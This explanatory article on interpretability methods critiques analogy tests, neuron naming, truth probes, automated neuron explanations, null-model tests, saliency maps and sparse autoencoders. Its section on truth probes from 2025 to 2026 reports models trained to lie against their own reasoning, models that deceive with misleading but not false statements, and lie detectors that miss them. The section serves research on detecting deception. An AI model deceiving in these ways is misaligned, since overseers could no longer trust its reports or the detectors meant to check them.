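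## Do neurons and features stand for the human concepts they are named after?

Researchers often name a neuron (a single unit of a network, which outputs one number) or a direction in activation space after a human concept such as gender, song titles or truth. The evidence for the name is usually a limited set of examples, which several other concepts might fit as well. A label can fit these examples well and still imply more than they support, as with the "dog detector" that may only be responding to fur. The choice of label can also hide a simple code, as the first labels that researchers tried on Othello-GPT's discs did.

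### King minus man plus woman

Before models such as BERT, language programs commonly gave each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that tend to occur near it. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov et al., 2013) reported the surprising result that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector closest to the one for "queen". This suggests that the step from "man" to "woman" is the same as the step from "king" to "queen", and that one direction in the space stands for gender.

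The same method can solve any analogy of the form "A is to B as C is to what?" It computes

x = C − A + B

and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to x. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors and equals 1 when they point the same way. Most programs also apply a rule that the answer may not be A, B or C.

That rule matters more than it seems to. In an invented vocabulary of six words, each represented by two numbers, the step from "man" to "woman" is (2, 4) − (2, 3) = (0, 1), so "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is (9, 2) + (0, 1) = (9, 3).

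| Word | Vector | Cosine similarity to (9, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| king | (9, 2) | 0.995 |
| queen | (8, 5) | 0.972 |
| man | (2, 3) | 0.789 |
| woman | (2, 4) | 0.707 |
| boy | (1, 3) | 0.600 |
| girl | (1, 5) | 0.496 |

The closest word is "king", and the method answers "queen" only because the rule excludes "king". These vectors have no consistent step for gender, since the step from "king" to "queen" is (−1, 3). The method picks "queen" because it is the nearest permitted word to "king". It would still pick "queen" if we reversed the step, going from "woman" to "man". That leads to (9, 1), whose similarity is 0.90 to "queen" and 0.42 to "boy".

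Real word vectors behave in much the same way. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested the method on a standard set of 14 analogy categories, including capitals, currencies and plurals. Without the rule, the nearest word was C ("king" in the example) in 93% of cases and B ("woman") in another 5%. With the rule, many problems in some categories could be solved without the analogy. Returning the nearest neighbour of C, without using A or B, solved 70% of the plural problems, because "bananas" is already close to "banana". Stepping in the wrong direction still solved 45% of the plural problems.

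Linzen granted that a person solving an analogy would also leave out the three given words. But when a programmer builds this common sense into the search, a correct answer is weaker evidence about how the vectors are arranged. The steps do carry some information, since for one set of vectors the full method solved 60% of the problems overall, 36 percentage points more than the nearest-neighbour shortcut.

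### Doctors and nurses

Researchers also used analogies to expose prejudice. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) took its title from one such result, and "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" became another standard example. In *Fair is Better than Sensational* (2019), Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot pointed out that the usual programs could not have answered "doctor", because they excluded the three given words from the possible answers. When the researchers removed this rule, the answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" changed from "nurse" to "doctor", and the answer to the analogy in the 2016 title changed from "homemaker" to "computer programmer".

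These new answers don't show that the vectors are free of bias. Without the rule, the method nearly always returns one of the given words, whatever the analogy, and its accuracy on the standard test set falls from 74% to 21%. So neither version of the query is a good test for bias. Nissim and colleagues stressed that word vectors do encode human biases, which other methods measure better.

Nissim and colleagues also examined how researchers choose queries and report the answers. The first version of one 2019 paper presented "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police" as evidence of racial bias. The researchers had accidentally reversed the query, and the program had actually returned "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They had looked through a list of top answers for a biased one and found it even though the query was reversed. The third version of the paper used different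 queries. When Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce those, one of the reported words ranked 7,172nd on average in the list of answers.

There is still support for a weaker form of the idea of consistent directions. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, separated two effects that the standard test mixes together. The step from "France" to "Paris" might resemble the step from "China" to "Beijing" merely because both lead from a country to a city. In that case, the steps between mismatched pairs, such as France with London and China with Ottawa, would also be similar. If the vectors also encode which capital belongs to which country, the steps between correctly matched pairs should be more alike than those between mismatched ones. They measured both effects and concluded that the standard test is flawed but that several popular sets of word vectors do encode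 linguistic regularities.

### Naming a neuron from its strongest examples

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers commonly run a large collection of text through the network and read the passages that activate the neuron most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) used this method on BERT's final layer.

Three collections of text each suggested a clear name for neuron 221, but the names were unrelated. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the neuron responded most strongly to ones like "What is the meaning behind the song 'Angel' by Eric Clapton?", as if it detected song titles. In sentences from Wikipedia, the strongest examples began with a date and described a historical event, such as an air battle in September 1940. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

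Bolukbasi and colleagues then checked whether neuron 221 was unusual. They gave annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether the sentences in each set shared a pattern. Some sets contained the strongest examples for a neuron, some contained the strongest examples for a random direction in activation space, and some contained sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged each set. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were strong examples or random ones.

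| Sentences shown | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Strongest for one of 25 neurons | 80% |
| Strongest for one of 33 random directions | 82% |
| 29 random sets | 14% |

The patterns were real in the sense that random sentences rarely had them. But a typical neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text, and directions chosen at random looked just as meaningful as neurons. Researchers have made similar comparisons between sparse autoencoders and random baselines.

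A geographical analogy shows how a direction without a simple meaning can produce clear patterns. The ten northernmost towns in Italy are in the Alps, and the ten northernmost towns in Egypt are near the Mediterranean coast. Someone might conclude that "north" means mountains if they saw only the Italian list, or the sea if they saw only the Egyptian one. Each list looks coherent because neighbouring towns tend to be alike, and the lists differ because the two countries are in different places.

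BERT's activations have both of these properties. Sentences with similar content lie close together, so the ones at the far end of any direction are likely to resemble each other. The four collections also occupy largely separate regions, and a linear classifier could identify a sentence's collection with high accuracy. Reading only the top examples adds to the problem, because ten sentences out of 164,246 are 0.006% of the collection and tend to be unusual. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the others supplied 48% of all the top examples.

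Annotators also contributed to the illusion. One found 0.56 patterns per direction on average and another found 1.6, which recalls the people in Chapman and Chapman's experiments who saw expected relationships in unrelated drawings. But the annotators can't be the main cause, since they rarely agreed on a pattern in random sentences.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also found evidence that some directions in BERT have a stable, meaningful relationship to certain words. They divided the sentences of each collection into five groups, from weakest to strongest activation, and counted how often common words occurred in each group. For 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, depending on the collection, the word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. This happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, but that is still far more than chance would produce. Finding these directions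 requires looking at the whole range of activation in several kinds of text.

### Searching for truth without labels

If a language model had a feature for truth, people could use it to check whether the model's statements matched its own information. An ordinary probe for truth needs labelled examples, so it may learn what the labellers believe, and nobody can supply labels for questions that people can't answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that needs no labels, contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

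CCS turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the model's activation for each one. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word, so CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" statements and does the same for "No". A linear probe then assigns each statement a probability of being true, and training adjusts the probe to minimise

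loss = [p(Yes) − (1 − p(No))]² + [the smaller of p(Yes) and p(No)]²

averaged over all questions. The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own it would accept a probe that always answers 0.5. The other term prevents this by rewarding confident answers. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 the loss is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, while with 0.5 and 0.5 it is 0 + 0.5² = 0.25.

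Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In one model, starting the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. This would be expected if CCS detected what the model represents as true rather than what it outputs. However, Burns and colleagues cautioned that the unusual form of the prompt may have caused the drop, because right and wrong answers in the prompt had similar effects on the models.

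They justified the method by arguing that few features other than truth would have this consistency. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions has it. Let h be 1 if a question mentions an animal and 0 if it does not, and define a probe by

p(Yes) = h and p(No) = 1 − h

The two probabilities always add up to 1, and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero. This probe would answer "Yes" to "Are cats reptiles?" with complete confidence. Its loss doesn't distinguish it from a probe for truth, and the same argument applies to any other property.

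The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can compute them from a real model's activations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. CCS was meant to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of half the reviews, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the others. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Many of the probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly, and they differed from the rest only in their random starting points.

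Real datasets don't contain such markers, so Farquhar and colleagues tried a more natural addition, the opinion of a character called Alice, as in "Alice thinks it is positive", again chosen at random. The probes now predicted Alice's opinion rather than the tone of the review. In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice as someone who always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes then predicted Alice's answer on texts about companies, although two simpler methods mostly predicted the right answer.

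Even the name "Alice's opinion" may overstate what the probes found. Farquhar and colleagues noted that the probes could equally well be detecting whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the prompt match.

The original results have a fairly simple explanation. Once CCS has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the most prominent remaining difference between the paired statements in an ordinary dataset is often that one of them is correct, so almost any method that detects prominent differences will find it. In the experiments of Burns and colleagues, a standard technique that takes the direction of greatest variation, with no consistency loss, scored 70.1%, only about one point below CCS. The logic of negation, which had justified calling the result "knowledge", thus contributed little.

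### True, or true and widely believed?

Probes trained with labels can also fail to track the concept they are named after. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) used labelled statements to train probes on the late layers of LLaMA 30B, following Azaria and Mitchell's method. The probes judged statements of scientific facts with 81% to 83% accuracy, although they had been trained only on other subjects. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37% to 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised it to only 53% to 60%. The probes had probably learned something that correlates with truth in simple positive sentences.

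CCS did no better on the same kind of material, with accuracy between 50% and 57%. The lowest possible score is 50%, because the researcher chooses afterwards which end of the probe's scale to call "true". In two of the three layers tested, the probes achieved a low loss by detecting negation. On the last layer, they gave positive sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although about half of each were true.

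Levinstein and Herrmann also made an argument that does not depend on how well current probes perform. Researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, so their training sets leave out cases like "France is hexagonal". In the statements that remain, being true nearly always goes together with being true and widely believed, or being true and easy to verify online. A probe for any of these properties would score just as well. Further rules of logic don't separate them either, because any proposition and its negation have probabilities that add up to 1:

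P(true and widely believed) + P(false or not widely believed) = 1

This is a problem of identifiability, and a larger dataset of the same kind would not solve it.

Levinstein and Herrmann left open whether language models have beliefs. They thought that tracking the truth might help a model predict text, and that whether models do so is an empirical question. They used three conditions, proposed by the philosopher Harding, to decide when a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Someone may predict share prices well by reversing an unreliable uncle's advice, but these predictions are not the uncle's beliefs, since he does not act on them. A probe can likewise extract good answers that play no role in the model.

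### Truth probes in 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments show that truth probes detect more than wording, at least in some settings. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined directions that Marks and Tegmark had reported in 2023 as separating true statements from false ones. A classifier that used only the words of the statements, without a language model, scored close to chance on most of the datasets. In a harder test, this kind of classifier and the probes learned from statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, then judged statements about Spanish–English translation. The word-based classifier scored 0.49, while probes on models with 13 and 70 billion parameters both scored 0.97. Number comparisons and translations seem to share little that a probe could use other than something close to correctness.

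In the same study, probes trained only on "larger than" statements failed on "smaller than" statements. The probe on the larger model scored 0.55, and the one on the smaller model scored 0.07, which means it was wrong nearly every time. The classifier based on wording scored 0.00, presumably because numbers that tend to make "larger than" statements true tend to make "smaller than" statements false. So the probe on the smaller model may have learned much the same shortcut.

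A probe's results also depend on which layer it reads. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that a probe trained on simple factual statements separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. However, it got negated statements backwards between layers 4 and 10, and handled them well only from the middle layers on. Levinstein and Herrmann had tested layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, so their negative result can't be due to probing early layers, but a probe on the middle layers might have done better.

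A lie detector has to compare what a model outputs with what the model represents as true, so a feature for factual correctness isn't enough. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four detectors, two of which were activation probes. When prompts instructed models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Cooney also tested the detectors on 13 models that had learned in training to give answers contradicting the beliefs expressed in their written reasoning. Both activation probes did much worse on these models. Only a detector that read the written reasoning still did well, with 82% accuracy, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to confirm the hidden beliefs. Cooney concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

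The labels may also be too simple. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) argues that existing methods rest on three flawed assumptions, and proposes a probe that sorts statements into more than two classes. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. A perfect falsehood detector would miss these statements, so it would be a mistake to call it a "deception detector".

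### Explanations written by language models

Large models have too many neurons and features for people to name by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) estimated that the largest models might require hundreds of millions of explanations, or even billions. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the task to GPT-4. For each neuron in GPT-2 XL, the procedure has three steps:

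1. GPT-4 receives passages that activate the neuron, with the activation at each word, and writes a short explanation such as "days of the week".
2. GPT-4 receives other passages and the explanation, without the activations, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each word.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Scoring explanations is clearly better than just reading the top examples, because an explanation can fail. OpenAI reported in its summary of the work that the vast majority of the explanations for 307,200 neurons scored poorly, while more than 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8. OpenAI also warned that the explanations describe only a correlation, and that some neurons may represent concepts that people have no words for.

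*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied a stricter test to 300 of the explanations that scored at least 0.8. Under this test, an explanation such as "days of the week" is fully correct only if the neuron activates on every day of the week and on nothing else. On average, 64% of the words an explanation covered activated the neuron (precision), and the explanation covered 50% of the words that activated it (recall). The "days of the week" neuron activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A neuron for "color-related words" responded to violet and pink but not to magenta.

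These explanations still contain information. When Huang and colleagues paired explanations with neurons at random, a measure that combines precision and recall fell from 0.56 to 0. But among the 300, explanations that GPT-4 scored higher did not tend to do better on the stricter test (the correlation was −0.1). GPT-4's scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, so a strong correlation would have been hard to detect.

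An explanation can score well and still be wrong because the score uses only ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", and GPT-4 explains it as "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is false. The error appears only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of that is

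1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

and the explanation can get a perfect score the other 99.5% of the time. The research group EleutherAI likewise describes this kind of scoring as favouring explanations that are too broad. Its example is a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" covers every real case and many false ones, but a small sample contains few of the false ones.

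Huang and colleagues also tested whether the explained neurons do what their names suggest. If certain neurons encode years, copying their values from a run on "The year after 2000 is" into a run on "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. The researchers tried tasks of this kind with numbers, verb tenses and places. In most tasks, the neurons that GPT-4's explanations picked out had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Neurons chosen by measuring which ones were active on the relevant words had far more effect. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure produced 80% of the effect.

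The failure may be partly due to the neurons rather than GPT-4's descriptions of them. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as expected, and even the successful groups contained hundreds of neurons. If a concept is spread over that many neurons, no single one should be named after it, however good the explanation. Vague wording also makes explanations hard to refute. More than 30% of all the explanations contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear, for example, whether "pizza and related food items" covers lasagne.

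### Whose knowledge does a description contain?

Newer methods use a language model to describe an activation directly. Researchers insert the activation from the model under study into a second model, often a copy of the first, and ask the second model about it. The description might draw on the activation, but it might also draw on information already stored in the second model. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two of these methods on questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country has.

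The comparison system received the original text and the question, but no activation. With Llama 3.1, it answered 64% of the questions correctly, the same as the better of the two description methods, while the other scored 38%. With a second model, Ministral, the comparison system scored 68%, and the description methods scored 61% and 27%. A method can therefore do well on this test without revealing anything about the model under study beyond the text the model has read.

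Li and colleagues then showed how this could happen by training a separate model to reconstruct the original text from the activations and giving a language model only the reconstruction. On most question types, the language model's answers were about as accurate as those of the better description method. This fits Pimentel and colleagues' argument that activations preserve the sentence that produced them. A model that describes activations can in effect recover the input and answer from its own general knowledge.

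The equal scores alone don't prove that the describing model answers from its own knowledge, because when both models know the same facts, the answer is the same whichever model's knowledge it uses. Li and colleagues therefore built another test, in which the describing model knew things that the model under study did not. It often answered from its own knowledge, in effect attributing that knowledge to the other model. Human researchers do something similar when they see a familiar concept in ten sentences, and a fluent description makes this harder to notice.

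### What would justify a name

A feature named "days of the week" should respond to all seven days, including abbreviations and rare uses, in novels and legal documents as well as in news. Researchers should test this on examples of the concept rather than on the feature's strongest activations, because a list of those can't contain the cases that the feature misses.

The feature should also be inactive on everything else, which is a demanding condition when the concept is rare. If a million words of text mention a day of the week 100 times, a feature that responds to all 100 mentions and to only 0.1% of the other words will respond to about 1,000 other words. Only about 9% of the words it responds to will be days of the week. A researcher who tested it on 100 day names and 100 other words would probably see no errors.

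Finally, changing the feature should have the effect you would expect from its name. If researchers copy the feature's value from a run on "The day after Friday is" into a run on "The day after Monday is", the model should answer "Saturday" instead of "Tuesday", and its answers to questions about months should stay the same. Random changes of the same size should not have this effect. If a group of neurons passes this test but no single neuron does, the name should be given to the group.

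The hardest requirement for a representation of truth is Harding's condition that it must be able to misrepresent. If a model has absorbed a common misconception, a feature for what the model takes to be true should be active on statements of that misconception. A probe that marks those statements as false would classify them correctly but misreport what the model believes. Testing this requires independent knowledge of what the model believes, and Farquhar and colleagues observed that there is no well-defined procedure for obtaining it. Cooney's models trained to lie are an attempt to create cases where the model's belief is known.

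Few features will meet all these conditions, but a researcher can choose a name no broader than the tests support. For example, "active on 'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" is a better name than "the word 'stop'" and is easier to refute.

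## Would the same analysis find the structure in an untrained network?

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. A standard analysis of the scans found areas in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical errors in interpretability research, attributes the result to a failure to correct for multiple comparisons.

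A scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes called voxels, and the analysis tests each one separately. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, a voxel that has nothing to do with the photographs passes the test 5% of the time. If there are 10,000 such voxels, about 500 will pass. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 10,000 tests, the new threshold is 0.000005, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm to at most 5%.

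The same paper describes a similar experiment with a version of BERT whose weights were all random. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over the words of each sentence. They tested whether the main directions of variation at each layer were correlated with the sentiment of the review, and some were, at p < 0.05. With 300 sentences, a correlation of about 0.11 reaches that threshold but accounts for only about 1.3% of the variation. The researchers deliberately left out the correction for multiple comparisons and did not expect these correlations to survive it.

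They also trained a simple probe on the random network's activations, and it predicted sentiment with some success on sentences it had not seen. Correcting for multiple tests does not remove this result. A random network gives every occurrence of "awful" the same starting vector, so the average over a sentence still reflects which words the sentence contains, and those words help predict sentiment. The pattern the probe found was real, but it came from the reviews rather than from anything BERT had learned.

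### Ranking a network against random ones

The paper's remedy is a test that compares the real network with null models instead of with guessing:

1. Choose a statistic that measures how well the explanation fits, such as the accuracy of a probe.
2. Run the analysis on the real network and record the statistic.
3. Build *B* null models, for example by drawing new random weights *B* times, and repeat the whole analysis on each, including the training of the probe.
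4. Count the null models that score at least as high as the real network, and compute

p = (1 + count) / (*B* + 1)

If the real network were just another random one, it would be equally likely to take any of the *B* + 1 places in the ranking. Its chance of ranking first would be 1/(*B* + 1), which is the smallest p-value the test can give. With *B* = 20 null models this is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the test can reach p < 0.05 only if the real network ranks above all of them. If it ranks below even one, the p-value is 2/21, or about 0.095. With 100 null models the smallest p-value is about 0.0099, and the real network can rank below four of them and still reach p < 0.05.

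If the researcher runs this test on every layer, the multiple-comparisons problem from the salmon study returns. With twelve layers, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, and a p-value that low requires at least 239 null models.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks as null models. For sentiment, now with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks, though the later layers showed a growing advantage. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat the baseline of always choosing the most common tag.

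The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. Here the null models kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. The random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, so most of the location information in the trained model was already in its word vectors. By the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, partly because the random networks differ so little from one another.

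### What different null models rule out

A null model has to lack the structure in question but otherwise resemble the real network. Researchers can build one in several ways, and the choice determines what a successful test means.

| Null model | What it preserves | What the real network rules out by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Architecture and input | The architecture and input are enough to produce the result |
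| Random layers above trained word vectors | Architecture, input and word vectors | The word vectors are enough |
| Randomly rotated activations | All distances and angles between activations | Any other set of axes would look as meaningful as the neurons |
| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | The probe fitted a chance pattern |
| Early training checkpoint | Architecture, input and some learning | The structure was already there at that stage of training |

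Shuffling the labels would not have exposed the problem with the sentiment probe. Shuffling destroys the link between words and sentiment, so a probe trained on shuffled labels does no better than guessing. A probe trained on a random network with the correct labels would also beat that baseline.

Rotation is useless against an ordinary linear probe for a different reason. Such a probe computes a weighted sum *w* · *h* of an activation *h*. If *Q* is a rotation, then

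(*Qw*) · (*Qh*) = *w* · *h*

so the probe can undo the rotation by rotating its weights, and its accuracy stays the same. Rotation is informative about claims that single neurons have meanings, because it replaces the neurons with arbitrary directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues made much the same comparison when they found that random directions in BERT looked as meaningful as its neurons.

Comparing the trained network with an early checkpoint is the most demanding of these tests if the structure is supposed to explain an ability that appears late in training. A structure that is equally clear before and after the network acquires the ability can't be the whole explanation.

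### Saliency maps

The best-known check using random networks comes from image recognition. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether popular kinds of saliency map depend on what a network has learned. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to the network's decision. Many kinds start from the gradient, which measures how much the network's score for a class, such as "junco" (a small bird), would change if a pixel became slightly brighter.

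One test replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, until nothing trained was left. Plain gradient maps changed substantially, as did maps from Grad-CAM, a method that works from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, produced almost the same picture of the bird in the test image throughout. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM.

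Another test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation's maps for these networks looked somewhat different, yet they still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. A viewer could easily accept such a map as an explanation, although the network had learned no general connection between the digit's shape and its label.

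Two other methods, gradient × input and integrated gradients, had mixed results. The first multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient:

relevance of a pixel = pixel value × gradient

In images of handwritten digits the background pixels are 0, so their relevance is 0 and the shape of the digit appears even if the gradient is random. After randomisation, the bird was still recognisable in the maps from both methods. But the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, no longer matched those in the original maps, a change that would not be visible from the strength of the highlighting alone.

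Adebayo and colleagues also compared the saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a neural network. The output closely resembled some of the maps. The researchers warned that people who interpret highlighted edges as the reason for a classification risk confirmation bias. A viewer expects a bird classifier to rely on the bird, and an outline of the bird fits that expectation whether or not the outline depends on the classifier.

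Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to using the randomisation test to rank methods. One of their arguments concerns the similarity score that researchers often use to compare the maps before and after randomisation. For two maps A and B, it contains the factor

(2 × covariance of A and B + *C*) / (variance of A + variance of B + *C*)

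where *C* is a small constant. If the two maps are unrelated noise, their covariance is zero and the score is close to zero. A method that ignored the network and returned random dots would therefore pass with an excellent score. Gradient maps are often noisy, which may be part of the reason they do well.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay the same after randomisation. If the lower layers of a network do not respond to the surface of a lake, random layers above them can't respond to it either, and a correct map will leave the lake blank before and after. Some networks also have connections that skip layers, so randomising one layer may hardly change the output. In a separate test, they blurred the regions that each map marked as important and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed the gradient methods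 that had done better under randomisation.

These are good reasons not to rank methods by their similarity scores. They give weaker support for treating Guided Backpropagation's maps as evidence of what a network has learned, because those maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. Binder and colleagues themselves accept that a good method should be sensitive to a model's parameters.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

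Language models raise the same question on a much larger scale. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

activation ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

The vectors *d*₁ to *d*ₘ are the feature directions, which make up the decoder. The encoder computes the strengths *z*₁ to *z*ₘ, nearly all of which are zero for any one word. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept, and they usually check this with the automated explanations described in the previous section.

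For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on several Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of them. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Another kept the trained word vectors and randomised the rest, and a third used the models' weights from before training. As a control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of word vectors, drawing new noise each time a word occurred so that no word had a consistent representation.

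For each SAE, a language model wrote explanations of 100 features. It then used each explanation to judge whether the words highlighted in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest model, Pythia-6.9b, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest, Pythia-70m, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. The Pythia-70m result agrees with earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, who found that such scores separated trained from random single-layer networks.

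The explanations of the random networks' features were correct. A feature that responds only to the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe, and an SAE can find it in any network that gives "Tuesday" a consistent vector. Heap and colleagues used the entropy of each feature's activation across different words to measure how closely it was tied to particular words. A feature that responds to a single word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from lower to higher layers, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise.

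The trained and randomised models therefore had different features, but the usual score did not reflect the difference. Entropy is only a rough measure of abstraction. In the control, words had no consistent vectors, so the features had high entropy even though they were meaningless.

The first version of the study was titled "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers". The current title is a claim about the metrics instead, which fits the evidence better.

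### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

A researcher can also keep the trained network and randomise the tool. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3 8B. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted kinds:

- In the frozen-decoder SAE, the feature directions are random and never change, and only the encoder learns.
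- In the frozen-encoder SAE, the weights that determine which inputs activate a feature are random, while the thresholds and the directions learn.
- In the soft-frozen SAE, the encoder learns freely, and each direction can move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stays at 0.8 or above.

According to the abstract, these baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The probing score measures how accurately the single most relevant feature identifies a concept, such as a person's profession. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

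No single baseline achieved all of these scores. The table shows averages over three training runs for one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma. Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average activation.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
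| Soft-frozen | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

"Nearly matched" fairly describes the best baseline on each measure, but no single baseline nearly matched the trained SAE overall. The baseline that matches it on editing does worse on probing, and the one that comes closest on probing does much worse on editing. Across all the models, layers and designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, and in all 30 on explained variance.

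The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than its name suggests. Let *r* be a feature's random starting direction and *f* a meaningful direction at right angles to it. The rule allows the SAE to learn

*d* = 0.8*r* + 0.6*f*

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to *f*. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and in a space that large a purely random direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 to any given feature. Training can thus add a lot of information within the limit. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of at most 0.31 to *f*, probing fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing from 0.728 to 0.681. Room to learn the directions therefore explains some of the soft-frozen SAE's success but probably not most of it.

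The frozen decoder's good probing score can be explained more simply by the number of features available. The Gemma SAEs have 73,728, and the test picks the one that best separates examples of a concept from other text, so some will do fairly well by luck. Some of the salmon's voxels also stood out by chance, but the chosen feature can keep working on new text, because even a random direction in a trained network's activations carries some information about many concepts.

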